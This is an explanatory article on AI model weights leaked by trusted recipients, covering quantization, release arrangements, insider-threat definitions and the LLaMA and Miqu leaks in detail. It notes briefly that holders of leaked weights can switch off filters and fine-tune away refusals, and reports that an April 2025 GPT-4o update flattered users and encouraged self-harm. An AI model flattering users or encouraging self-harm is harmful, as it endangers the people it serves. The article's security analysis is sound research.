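# AI Model Weight Leaks by Trusted Recipients Who Mean No Harm

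## What is a leak by an authorized recipient?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a weight leak is the release of those numbers to people the developer did not choose. Some models have leaked because someone the developer had given the weights to passed them on, though discussion of leaks mostly concerns hackers and spies. The two best-known cases are LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked through an early-access customer in 2024. Nobody has shown that either leaker took money or held a grudge against the developer. RAND (2024), the US research organization, wrote in its study of weight security that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about LLaMA and Miqu.

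### Weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program converts a piece of text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and predicts the text that comes next. Training on a vast body of text adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The developer then saves the weights in one or a few files. People give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is essentially its number of weights, so a 70-billion-parameter model has about 70 billion weights.

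Anyone with a copy of a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it, because the expensive work of training is already done. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The person still needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of layers that the program has to follow. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers need to know it, and an outsider may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

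Anyone who has the file can also get around the developer's safeguards. Companies that run their own models use filters to catch harmful requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who runs a private copy can switch these filters off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training on a modest amount of new data (fine-tuning) can remove them too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of publicly available text models that users have fine-tuned to remove refusals.

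The developer also cannot take the file back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A website can delete its copy, which makes a model harder to find, but other people keep their copies and go on making more. A torrent makes even deletion difficult, because the people who download the file also share it with one another and no single host can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues are writing about models that developers published on purpose. A leaked file is just as hard to recall, but its users have no license from the developer.

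### File size and quantization

How easily a model spreads depends partly on how big the file is, and the arithmetic is simple:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly distribute weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that, of the two versions, only the 4-bit one fits on a single H100, a data-center AI processor with 80 GB of memory.

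Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the converting program picks a scale for each block of 32 weights. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7, the 16 values that 4 bits can express. To use the model, the program multiplies each whole number by the scale again. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 2.74, rounds to 3, and comes back as 0.15, so the model runs on slightly inaccurate weights. Each extra bit roughly halves the spacing between the available values, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

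Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts for 4 bits, because they also store the scales and usually keep some weights at higher precision. The *quantize* documentation page for llama.cpp, free software for running models on ordinary computers, lists a popular "4-bit" version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 43.1 GB, or about 4.9 bits per weight. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes 249.1 GB in the same format, compared with roughly 810 GB at 16 bits.

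Quantization can remove most of a model's file size with little loss of quality. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted the small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into 13 quantized formats and ran each on five standard tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The 16-bit original averaged 69.5, while a popular 4-bit format averaged 69.2 with a file 69% smaller. Scores dropped more at 3 bits, where the most compressed version averaged 65.5 and fell from 77.6 to 68.3 on mathematics.

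Larger models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while peak memory use dropped from 148.2 to 53.6 GB. But the 8-bit version answered only 65.1% correctly, so the method of conversion can matter more than the number of bits. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), a broader comparison of formats, also reports consistently small accuracy losses with 4-bit weights.

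A quantized copy is close to the original model and much easier to share. Miqu leaked in this form. Rounding discards information, however, so someone who has only the 4-bit file cannot recover the original 16-bit numbers.

### Ways of sharing a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the common division of AI models into open and closed with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. For leaks, the most important point on this scale is where the weights file leaves the developer's computers. Four arrangements cover the cases.

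| Arrangement | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access (including APIs) | The developer and its hosting providers | Watch how people use the model, change it, cut users off |
| Early access | Only the developer if it hosts the model; the customer too if the developer delivers the file | Everything above if it hosts the model; otherwise rely on the contract |
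| Gated release | Every applicant whom the developer approves | Choose the applicants and enforce the license |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the file | Publish a better version |

Hosted access is the basis of what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes structured access as offering a model's capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Users of a hosted model can misuse it, but they can't leak its weights because they never receive them.

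Early access means that selected customers can use a model before its general release, whether or not they receive the weights. A bank that tests an unreleased model through an API poses no direct risk to the weights, but if it runs the model on its own servers, perhaps to keep its data in-house, some of its employees can copy them.

Gated release is a compromise between hosted and open release, and it has had respectable support. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) evaluates the risks of publishing the most capable models and, by MAIAM's account, recommends staged release and gated access instead of unrestricted publication. Outside researchers get most of what they want from an open model, and the developer knows who they are. But the arrangement depends on every recipient keeping the weights private. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has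 a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the weights on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

When that happens, the public gets roughly what *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* calls a "non-gated downloadable" model, one that anyone can download. A fully open model would also include the training data, source code and documentation.

### The two tests

A disclosure counts as an enthusiast leak if an authorized recipient makes it deliberately and without meaning to hurt the model's developer. The recipient wants to share the model, use it or get credit for it.

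A person has legitimate access if the developer knowingly gave the weights, under conditions, to them or to the organization they work for. Security specialists call such people insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, including contractors, vendors and other outsiders trusted with sensitive information. Both an academic approved to download the weights and an engineer at a customer's firm who has never met anyone at the developer are therefore insiders.

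Leaks are harder to classify when the weights pass through several people. If an approved researcher gives a copy to a friend, and the friend posts it on a public forum, the researcher is the leaker and the friend is a redistributor, even though the public sees only the friend's post.

Intent is a harder question, partly because standard security vocabulary has no good category for a deliberate, friendly disclosure. CISA divides insider threats into unintentional ones, which come from carelessness or accident, and intentional ones, which it describes as actions to harm an organization for personal benefit or out of a grievance. It notes that people often use "intentional" and "malicious" as synonyms. The agency revised its fuller guide in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) still summarizes the possibilities as malicious conduct, negligence or unintentional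 actions. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry association, instead defines "unintentional" threats as any harmful acts by an insider without malicious intent. Read literally, that includes a person who uploads a model on purpose to please other people, although INSA's own examples are accidental disclosures, phishing and lost records.

Writers on AI security also overlook enthusiasm as a motive. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should disclose about models they use internally, lists reasons an insider might misuse or copy a model, including personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for foreign adversaries, but it does not list enthusiasm.

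The closest existing concept is the nonmalicious security violation. In *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011) surveyed computer users about breaches of security policy that people commit knowingly but without malicious intent. An enthusiast leak is a breach of this kind with unusually serious consequences.

A leak without hostility can still do harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo mainly about AI systems as insiders, points out that the usual US definitions of insider risk do not require malice. Harm counts even if the insider believed the act was righteous or harmless. "Without hostility" therefore describes only the leaker's intent.

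### What falls outside

A hacker who breaks into a developer's servers and steals a model is not an authorized recipient, because the developer never trusted the hacker with it. This is true even if the hacker admires the model and gives it away for free.

Accidental exposure is not a leak, because a leak is intentional. US security training separates deliberate "leaks" from accidental "spills", as Pistillo and colleagues note, and an engineer who leaves a storage folder open to the internet has caused a spill. Negligence is closer to a leak, because negligent insiders, according to CISA, generally know the rules and choose to ignore them. But someone who copies weights to an unprotected home server to save time, unlike someone who posts a download link, isn't trying to give them to other people.

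Sale and espionage resemble a leak by an authorized recipient in that the insider has authorized access and discloses the material deliberately. They differ in purpose, because the insider acts for payment or to benefit another party. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for the benefit of China. He did not publish them. Such cases are typically kept secret because a buyer pays for something that competitors lack, and a free public upload would destroy that value.

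Whistleblowers disclose information to expose wrongdoing. They would normally need documents or testimony to do this, because model weights are a file of numbers and contain little evidence of how a company has behaved.

Protest leaks are the hardest to separate from enthusiast leaks, because the two uploads would look identical from the outside. A leaker who wants to punish the developer, or to wreck its policy of restricted release, is acting against the developer and falls outside the definition. But many people in AI research believe that models should be open to all. If one of them posted a gated model because they thought the public should have it, with no ill will toward the developer, that would count as an enthusiast leak.

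A leaker's motive nearly always has to be inferred. Leakers are often anonymous, and those whom a developer identifies have good reason to describe their motives favorably. The developer's account is also evidence, but a company may prefer to blame an overeager fan rather than admit to poor security or an angry partner. The remaining evidence is circumstantial: where the file appeared, whether anyone asked for money, and what the leaker wrote alongside it.

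A leaker can also have more than one motive. Someone might upload the weights both to spare colleagues the wait for approval and to win admiration in a chat room. The leak still qualifies as long as the uploader was not also seeking payment or trying to harm the developer. Those two motives are the easiest to hide. An anonymous upload with no price and no manifesto may well come from an enthusiast, but it could also come from someone hiding a grudge.

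## How did Meta's LLaMA weights spread from approved researchers to anyone?

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and by March 3 anyone could download its weights. Someone had posted them as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and other people then put copies where they were faster and easier to download. The files very probably came through a download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, whose name has never become public. The fullest first-hand account of motives comes from Shawn Presser, a researcher who helped spread the weights after someone else had leaked them.

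### The release to researchers

LLaMA was a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said they would help researchers who lack large computers, because smaller models need far less computing power to test and adapt. The license allowed only noncommercial use and focused on research. Meta said it would decide on access case by case. It invited applications from academic researchers, industrial research laboratories, and people affiliated with government, civil society and universities.

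The announcement also describes Meta as "publicly releasing" LLaMA, which was only partly true. Anyone could read the program that ran the models, because Meta had put it on GitHub, a website where developers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. But Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved.

According to the instructions on Meta's *LLaMA* GitHub page, an applicant filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a "signed" web address. The applicant pasted the address into a short script called download.sh and ran it to fetch the weights from Meta's server.

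A signed address contains a code that the server checks before it sends a file. The server normally checks nothing else, so the address works for anyone who has it until it expires or its owner cancels it. Meta therefore depended on each recipient to keep both the link and the files private. In a June letter from the U.S. Senate (2023), two senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them.

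According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, many people who applied for access to LLaMA, including industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts, complained that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason. By the end of the first week, a group of technically skilled people knew about LLaMA and could probably run at least the smaller versions, but had no official way to get them.

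### The torrent on 4chan

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the torrent to Friday, March 3. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the 4chan post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. That was Thursday morning or midday in the United States, so time zones do not explain the difference. The American outlets may have dated the leak from when the link spread beyond 4chan. On either date, the weights had stayed private for about a week.

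Analytics India Magazine also gives the most detail about the post. A user called "llamanon" put the link on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running discussion where hobbyists tried out chatbots for role-playing. The hobbyists wanted a model to use, and the magazine mentions no price or demand.

The magazine lists only the 7- and 65-billion-parameter models in the torrent, but the file list Presser published a day or two later includes all four sizes, which total 235 GB. The list labels the 33-billion-parameter model "30B". The largest model takes up 130.6 GB, or about 16 bits per weight, so people who downloaded the torrent had the model at full precision, not a quantized copy.

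At first it was unclear whether the files were genuine. On March 6, Reuters reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (Nellis, 2023) that it could not independently verify 4chan users' claims. Two days later, The Verge reported that several AI researchers had downloaded the files and considered them legitimate. One of them, the machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched.

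Presser's notes describe another check, which is harder to dispute. He downloaded the files from Meta's own server and then pointed the torrent at the same folder. Torrent software compares each piece's fingerprint with a list in the torrent and starts sharing the complete files only if every piece matches. His software began sharing at once, so unless he misreported the result, the files on 4chan were identical to the ones on Meta's server.

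### The request on Meta's GitHub page

Soon after the 4chan post, someone submitted a pull request (a proposed edit that a project's owners can accept or reject) asking Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official GitHub page. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process, since it also involved the Google form that applicants had to fill in. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternate set of weights.

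80 Level treats whoever wrote the first request as the leaker. This may be right, but the request is weak evidence for it, because anyone with a GitHub account and the torrent link could have written it without Meta's approval or even downloading the model. If someone other than the leaker wrote it, that person was a redistributor, and the joke about the form is no evidence of the leaker's motive. If the leaker wrote it, he or she was at least mocking Meta's restrictions, which makes the case a little more like a protest leak.

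The request also led to a theory that Meta did not mind the leak. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the link had been on Meta's page "for days" and asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt. Removing the request would not have affected the torrent, and Meta later demanded that websites take down copies of the model. Leaving the request up looks careless, but slowness and a lack of interest in policing a comment page explain the delay at least as well as a publicity stunt does.

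### Shawn Presser's copy

Presser, an independent AI researcher, did more than anyone else on record to make the leaked files easy to get. He had earlier created Books3, a collection of books for training language models, and helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open models. He gave his account of LLaMA mainly in a March 6 interview with The Verge, whose transcript he posted as shawwn (2023), and in the notes to his download script, which he published on GitHub under the same name in *llama-dl*.

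By this account, Presser heard about LLaMA and started downloading the torrent. His software estimated that the download would take more than 16 hours. He did not want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's server, the private link that Meta had sent to the leaker.

Meta's instructions required every approved recipient to paste a personal link into download.sh. Presser's notes describe the leaker's link as part of a script that came with the torrent, so the leaker had probably shared the whole download folder without removing the edited script. Analytics India Magazine instead describes a "unique identifier code" that Meta had put in the leaked model to catch leakers, but a personal download link fits the evidence better. Such a link ordinarily controls access, although it could also have shown Meta whose link the leaker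 used.

"I downloaded it from Facebook, actually," Presser told The Verge. The files did come from Meta's server, but through a link Meta had issued to someone else. Presser, who redistributed the files, was never an authorized recipient. He could not have started the leak, because he found the link in a torrent that was already circulating.

He was running the model within about half an hour, and he posted on Twitter about what he called a "secret cheat code". He also published llama-dl, a script that let anyone with a Mac or Linux computer download all four models with a single command. The link stopped working within about two hours, and when someone told him, he replied that he had expected it.

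Then he decided to host the files himself. He was at a party with friends at around 2 a.m. when, as he told The Verge, he "ran off to the basement" and began copying the weights to Cloudflare R2, an online storage service. According to an early copy of the *llama-dl* notes, the link was dead by 2:43 a.m. US Central time on March 5, and the replacement was ready by 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes later. He later remembered it taking 90 minutes.

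He chose R2 for its prices. Most storage companies charge an egress fee for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, so the person who offers a file pays each time someone downloads it. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, one download of the 235 GB would cost $11.75, and a thousand would cost $11,750. Presser had met this problem before, when he needed to distribute a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. R2 charges no egress fees, so one person could now supply a very large model to the public without a budget. In a later edit to the notes, theshawwn (2023) called R2 fast, reliable and "almost free".

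By Presser's measurements, the ways of getting the leaked files differed greatly in speed.

| Source of the files | Speed | Time for all 235 GB | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as of March 4 | 11 MB per second | About 6 hours | Nobody acting alone |
| Leaker's link to Meta's server | About 200 MB per second | 19 minutes | Meta |
| Presser's copy on R2 | 40 MB per second | 98 minutes | Presser or Cloudflare |

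Presser's post announcing the copy had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model as a result, but he had no count. The torrent would have reached many of the same people, and he pointed out in his notes that "determined hackers" could already get the model. His copy mainly made it more convenient to get. People could follow a link from Twitter to a documented script by a researcher who had put his name to it, instead of finding a link on 4chan or leaving a torrent running for hours.

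Presser also made the model look better. In the first few days, many people on Twitter thought LLaMA wrote poorly, which Presser blamed on the default settings of Meta's program. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program then chooses one. Meta's program used a fairly random setting (a "temperature" of 0.8) and had no repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already used less likely. Presser thought the model would keep repeating itself without this penalty. He changed the settings, asked for an autobiography of the android Data from *Star Trek*, and was amazed by the detail. He judged the results by eye rather than with a systematic test, and shared both the examples and the improved code. CyberScoop cited his *Star Trek* examples in its report on the leak.

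### Presser's reasons

Presser explained his reasons at length, much of it that same night. Most simply, he wrote, he was "impatient and curious" to try the largest model on a cluster of eight processors and did not want to wait until the next day. He also preferred an ordinary download to "dealing with a torrent", and he called the extra speed "just a nice bonus".

He also thought that individual hackers, meaning hobbyist programmers, should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He answered the objection that nobody would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements by saying, "No, but we're not there yet." He thought open access to models might become dangerous within the next ten years, but he did not think LLaMA was dangerous. He noted that people had called GPT-2 dangerous four years earlier, and it had not caused widespread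 harm.

He told The Verge that it was "very gratifying" to think of thousands of people getting the model. Asked about his other projects, he said he was happiest doing "stuff that makes the rounds on twitter and has a real impact". He evidently cared about public credit, though that is hard to separate from the pleasure of being useful.

He acknowledged in his notes that knowingly using a private link intended for someone else might be illegal. He reasoned that Meta would not go after people for using something it advertised as "open source", because doing so would hurt its reputation among AI researchers. He also warned that Meta's lawyers might object to readers charging for access to the model.

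Someone who has just broken a company's rules has reason to describe himself as a friend of science, but Presser's account is better evidence than most. He published it under his own name, explained the method in enough detail for others to check, and charged nothing. The account also shows that he did not think much of the model when he copied it, a detail that someone polishing his story would probably have left out. In his notes from that night, he guessed that LLaMA was probably not as good as OpenAI's models and complained that one version seemed unable to identify Captain Picard. By March 6 he was calling it "something incredible". Since he spread the weights before he came to admire the model, curiosity explains that first decision better than admiration does.

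None of this is evidence about the leaker. Presser and the leaker may have had similar motives, but Presser did not know who the leaker was. Their choices also differed, because the leaker broke an agreement with Meta by making a private file public, while Presser had no such agreement and copied a file that thousands of strangers could already download.

### Meta's response

Meta probably began by shutting down the leaker's link. Presser assumed that Meta had noticed the traffic and done this, and the timing supports his assumption, since the link failed within hours of his announcement. But signed links can also expire automatically, so Meta may not have stepped in.

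On Monday, March 6, Meta told the press that the model was "not accessible to all" and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also told Reuters that it had handled LLaMA like earlier models and did not plan to change its approach. The Verge attributes the line about circumvention to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, and adds that Meta refused to answer questions about whether the leaked files were authentic or where they came from. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* notes that the company did not deny the leak.

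Meta's wording is ambiguous. An approved researcher who posts the weights has broken the terms but has not got around the approval process. The phrase better fits people who downloaded the torrent without applying, or an applicant who lied on the form. Meta may have meant either, or it may have chosen a vague phrase to admit as little as possible. Meta also wrote "tried," which leaves open whether anyone succeeded.

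Meta's decision to keep the strategy was defensible. The weights were already public, so withdrawing access from approved researchers would not have recalled any copies, and it would have punished those who had followed the terms. But the decision also meant that Meta still relied on the arrangement that had just failed.

Meanwhile, Meta began asking websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, posted one of the notices and warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights. According to the notice, Meta considered the upload unauthorized distribution that infringed its copyright or improperly used its property. Vice describes the copy named in the notice as a GitHub repository (a project folder), but Delangue's involvement suggests it was on Hugging Face. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI,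 mentions copies on both sites.

Presser's script stayed up for another two weeks. On March 20, OpSec Online, acting for Meta, sent GitHub a complaint, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to remove llama-dl and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. By then other users had made several hundred copies of the project, which GitHub calls forks. OpSec said it had reviewed a representative number of them and alleged that all or most infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

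llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from Cloudflare's R2 storage and did not contain them itself. The notice presumably applied to it because it covers "facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property as well as hosting it. Removing the script made Presser's copy harder to find, but the notice lists no Cloudflare address, and the files remained on R2 and on the computers of people who had already used the script.

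By this time there were too many copies for takedowns to matter much. CyberScoop had reported a variety of torrents within days of the leak. Neko Institute of Science's Hugging Face page, *LLaMA-7B-HF*, offered the 7-billion-parameter model converted to work with a popular programming library. It also offered a torrent of all the sizes, dated April 4, two weeks after Meta's complaint to GitHub. The page recommended the torrent to people who wanted to save Hugging Face's bandwidth, the same reason given to Meta in the pull request a month before.

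Users had also learned to plan for takedowns. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a Hugging Face discussion that edmundronald started about a LLaMA derivative, one person asked why anyone would want a torrent when the ordinary download was fast. Another suggested that a torrent would keep the model available if Meta had the page removed. A third said that a torrent already existed but that they could not legally link to it there. The GitHub page for llama-dl was online again in 2024 and 2025, though it is unclear why.

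Meta sent legal notices to websites and probably closed its own link, but it could not withdraw the torrent. Analytics India Magazine expected too much of the company when it took the torrent's continued availability as a sign that Meta had done nothing.

### What remains unknown

The leaker's identity is the largest unknown. Presser doubted that a Meta employee leaked the weights, because the torrent contained the kind of link that Meta sent to outside applicants. This is a reasonable inference, since an employee could presumably have copied the weights without applying. But the link identifies only the account that received it. The approved applicant might have forwarded the email to a colleague or friend, or someone might have broken into the applicant's email.

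It is also unclear whether the person Meta approved had applied honestly. They could have invented a university affiliation or used someone else's. Meta would still have sent the link deliberately, but the leak would then be a case of deception more than of misplaced trust. The post on 4chan does not settle the matter, since real researchers use the site too. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions a software engineer and 4chan user who built a chatbot on LLaMA and said his own download was legitimate. Nothing connects him to the leak, but his case suggests that a person could use 4chan and still have proper access.

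There is no statement of motive from the leaker comparable to Presser's, but the circumstances suggest enthusiasm. The leaker gave the weights away in a discussion for people who wanted to run chatbots at home, and apparently left a personal link in the files, which someone planning a careful attack on Meta would have had good reason to check for. These circumstances do not rule out resentment of Meta's application process, a wish to embarrass the company, or a belief that the model should have been public from the start. A belief that the model should have been public would still make this an enthusiast leak, but a wish to embarrass Meta would not.

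Meta may know more about the leak than it has said. Presser expected the company to check its list of links until it found the one in the torrent, and said he would be "shocked" if it did not. It is unknown whether Meta did this or ever confronted the person whose link it was.

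## How did Mistral's Miqu model leave an early-access customer?

Miqu is a language model of about 70 billion parameters that someone posted anonymously on Hugging Face around January 28, 2024. On January 31 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that his company had trained it and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. Mensch thus offered a motive within days, whereas the motive of LLaMA's leaker has to be inferred from circumstances. But he named neither the employee nor the customer, and no one else has publicly explained why the leak happened.

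### The upload

An account called miqudev uploaded the files. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them on 4chan the same day, and that people on X were soon sharing test results. Unlike LLaMA, which had spread from a torrent to ordinary websites, Miqu started on an ordinary website that could have removed it.

The uploader revealed little about the model. miqudev's *miqu 70b*, the 491-byte description posted with the files, called the model the "first model in the potential series", told people to use Mistral's prompt format, and warned them in capital letters not to change one technical setting. It didn't name a developer or license, or ask for money.

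### Three quantized files

On the page for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, people could download three versions, all quantized and all in the format that llama.cpp uses. Hugging Face counts 69 billion parameters in a later conversion of the model. Dividing each file's size in bits by that number gives the bits per weight:

| Version | File size | Calculation | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 25.5 × 8 ÷ 69 | 3.0 |
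| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 41.4 × 8 ÷ 69 | 4.8 |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 48.8 × 8 ÷ 69 | 5.7 |

The same model at 16 bits would take up 138 GB. An earlier version of the page has only the two smaller files, so miqudev uploaded the 5-bit file last. That file was the most accurate copy the public ever got.

A customer could easily have had no better version of Miqu than the three quantized files. A customer running the model on its own machines to keep its data in-house could fit any of them on one 80 GB data-center processor, but would need two for the 16-bit version. Mistral also had a reason to deliver only a quantized copy, since the customer could not turn it back into the original.

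The files are equally consistent with a customer who had the full model. Anyone with the 16-bit weights could have made all three versions with free software, and three sizes in a format popular with hobbyists look more like a package for the public than something a company would install. Nexesenex, a user who converted the leaked model into many other sizes, wrote in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* that the 2-bit file was "most probably" made from a 16-bit original, but gave no evidence. The leaker could also have had only the 5-bit file and shrunk it twice, as Nexesenex did. Mensch wrote that the employee leaked a "quantised" version, without saying who quantized it. If the employee did, he or she held back the best copy, perhaps out of caution or because 138 GB is a lot to upload.

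### How users guessed the origin

People suspected Mistral almost at once, partly because miqudev had given hints. Each question to a chat model goes between particular markers, and miqudev had labeled Miqu's "Mistral". VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asking whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Neither hint proved that the model was Mistral's, since anyone can train a model to use Mistral's markers and give it a suggestive name.

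Mistral's best model at the time was Mistral Medium, which the company had sold through its API since December 2023 without publishing the weights. The software company Second State reproduced a user's post that put Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu equaled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, on most of the tests users ran. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. But a commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* who had tried Miqu thought it was average for its size and refused too many requests.

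Nexesenex looked for technical clues to Miqu's origin. The setting that miqudev had told people not to change controls how the model tracks the order of tokens. It was 1,000,000 in Miqu, while models based on Meta's Llama 2 normally use 10,000. Miqu could also handle texts of about 32,000 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 4,000. The obvious alternative source was CodeLlama 70B, a programming model that Meta released the same week and that was supposed to have the same unusual setting.

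Nexesenex compared Miqu and CodeLlama by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Miqu's 2-bit version scored 3.86 on passages of 4,096 tokens and 3.69 on passages of 6,144, so it made good use of the extra text. CodeLlama's score rose from 5.61 to 153.56, which means it had stopped working. Another candidate was a version of Llama 2 that outside developers had adapted to 32,000 tokens. It scored 30.7 on a truthfulness test, compared with 41.5 for Miqu, even though the Miqu file was more heavily compressed. Nexesenex, a French speaker, also noticed that Miqu could hold a proper conversation in French.

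These results ruled out some known models but did not identify the developer, so users had only a good guess until Mensch spoke. Smol AI's *Model*, a digest of discussions on chat servers, lists other guesses from those days. One was that somebody had distilled Mistral Medium by training another model to imitate its answers. A distilled copy would also have resembled Mistral Medium in tests and in style, but it would not have been a leak of weights.

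### The rebuilt version and its descendants

Quantized files are convenient for running a model but awkward for changing it, because most software for further training and for merging models expects 16-bit weights. Users therefore made their own 16-bit versions. 152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf* is a 16-bit conversion of the 5-bit file, rearranged for PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use. The hosting company Featherless AI's listing, *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), dates this version to January 30, a day before Mensch's statement.

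The conversion only saved the rounded weights in a longer format, so it did not restore the lost precision. When 152334H gave the rebuilt model and its source the same prompt, their answers matched for 22 words and then diverged. Even so, the copy was good enough to build on, and it averaged 76.59 on the six tests of a public leaderboard.

Derivatives followed within a day. According to Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), the developers Undi and IkariDev published a further-trained version on January 31. Others made larger models without any training. One of these, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, stacks three overlapping blocks of the rebuilt model's 80 layers: the first 40, the middle 40 and the last 40. It has 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters, many of them duplicates. 152334H's page eventually listed 102 derivatives: 25 further-trained models, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small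 add-on files that change a model's behavior) and 14 quantized versions.

Nobody involved had a license from Mistral. In a discussion on miqudev's page, one user pointed out that a model without a license is proprietary by default, so people could not legally use it. Several developers wrote their own licenses anyway. The makers of MiquMaid barred commercial use. 152334H allowed almost everything except merging the weights with those of other models, though the page lists 50 merges. wolfram credited Mistral for the original and argued that nobody can own the copyright in weights that a machine produced. If that is right, neither these licenses nor any claim by Mistral had any force; otherwise, only Mistral could give permission.

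The missing license had at least one practical effect. In TNTOutburst's *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf marked as private or deleted*, a user asked why Hugging Face's leaderboard listed the rebuilt model as private or deleted, and a staff member replied that the site hides models whose pages lack a license label. The files themselves stayed available, as did the derivatives. In 2026 Featherless AI still offered the rebuilt model and a popular storytelling model from March 2024 that Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) describes as based on a leaked Mistral model.

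### Mensch's statement

Mensch explained the leak on X on January 31. He wrote that an employee of "one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He said Mistral had made the model to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It had retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in late September 2023. The leaked model was therefore about four months old. Mensch added that Mistral had made good progress since then.

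In his post, Mensch confirmed only that Mistral had trained Miqu and given it to early customers. He did not mention Mistral Medium. Second State wrote that many people took the post as a subtle confirmation that Miqu was Mistral Medium, and Smol AI called it confirmed. Miqu may have been an early version of Mistral Medium, or a separate model trained on similar data.

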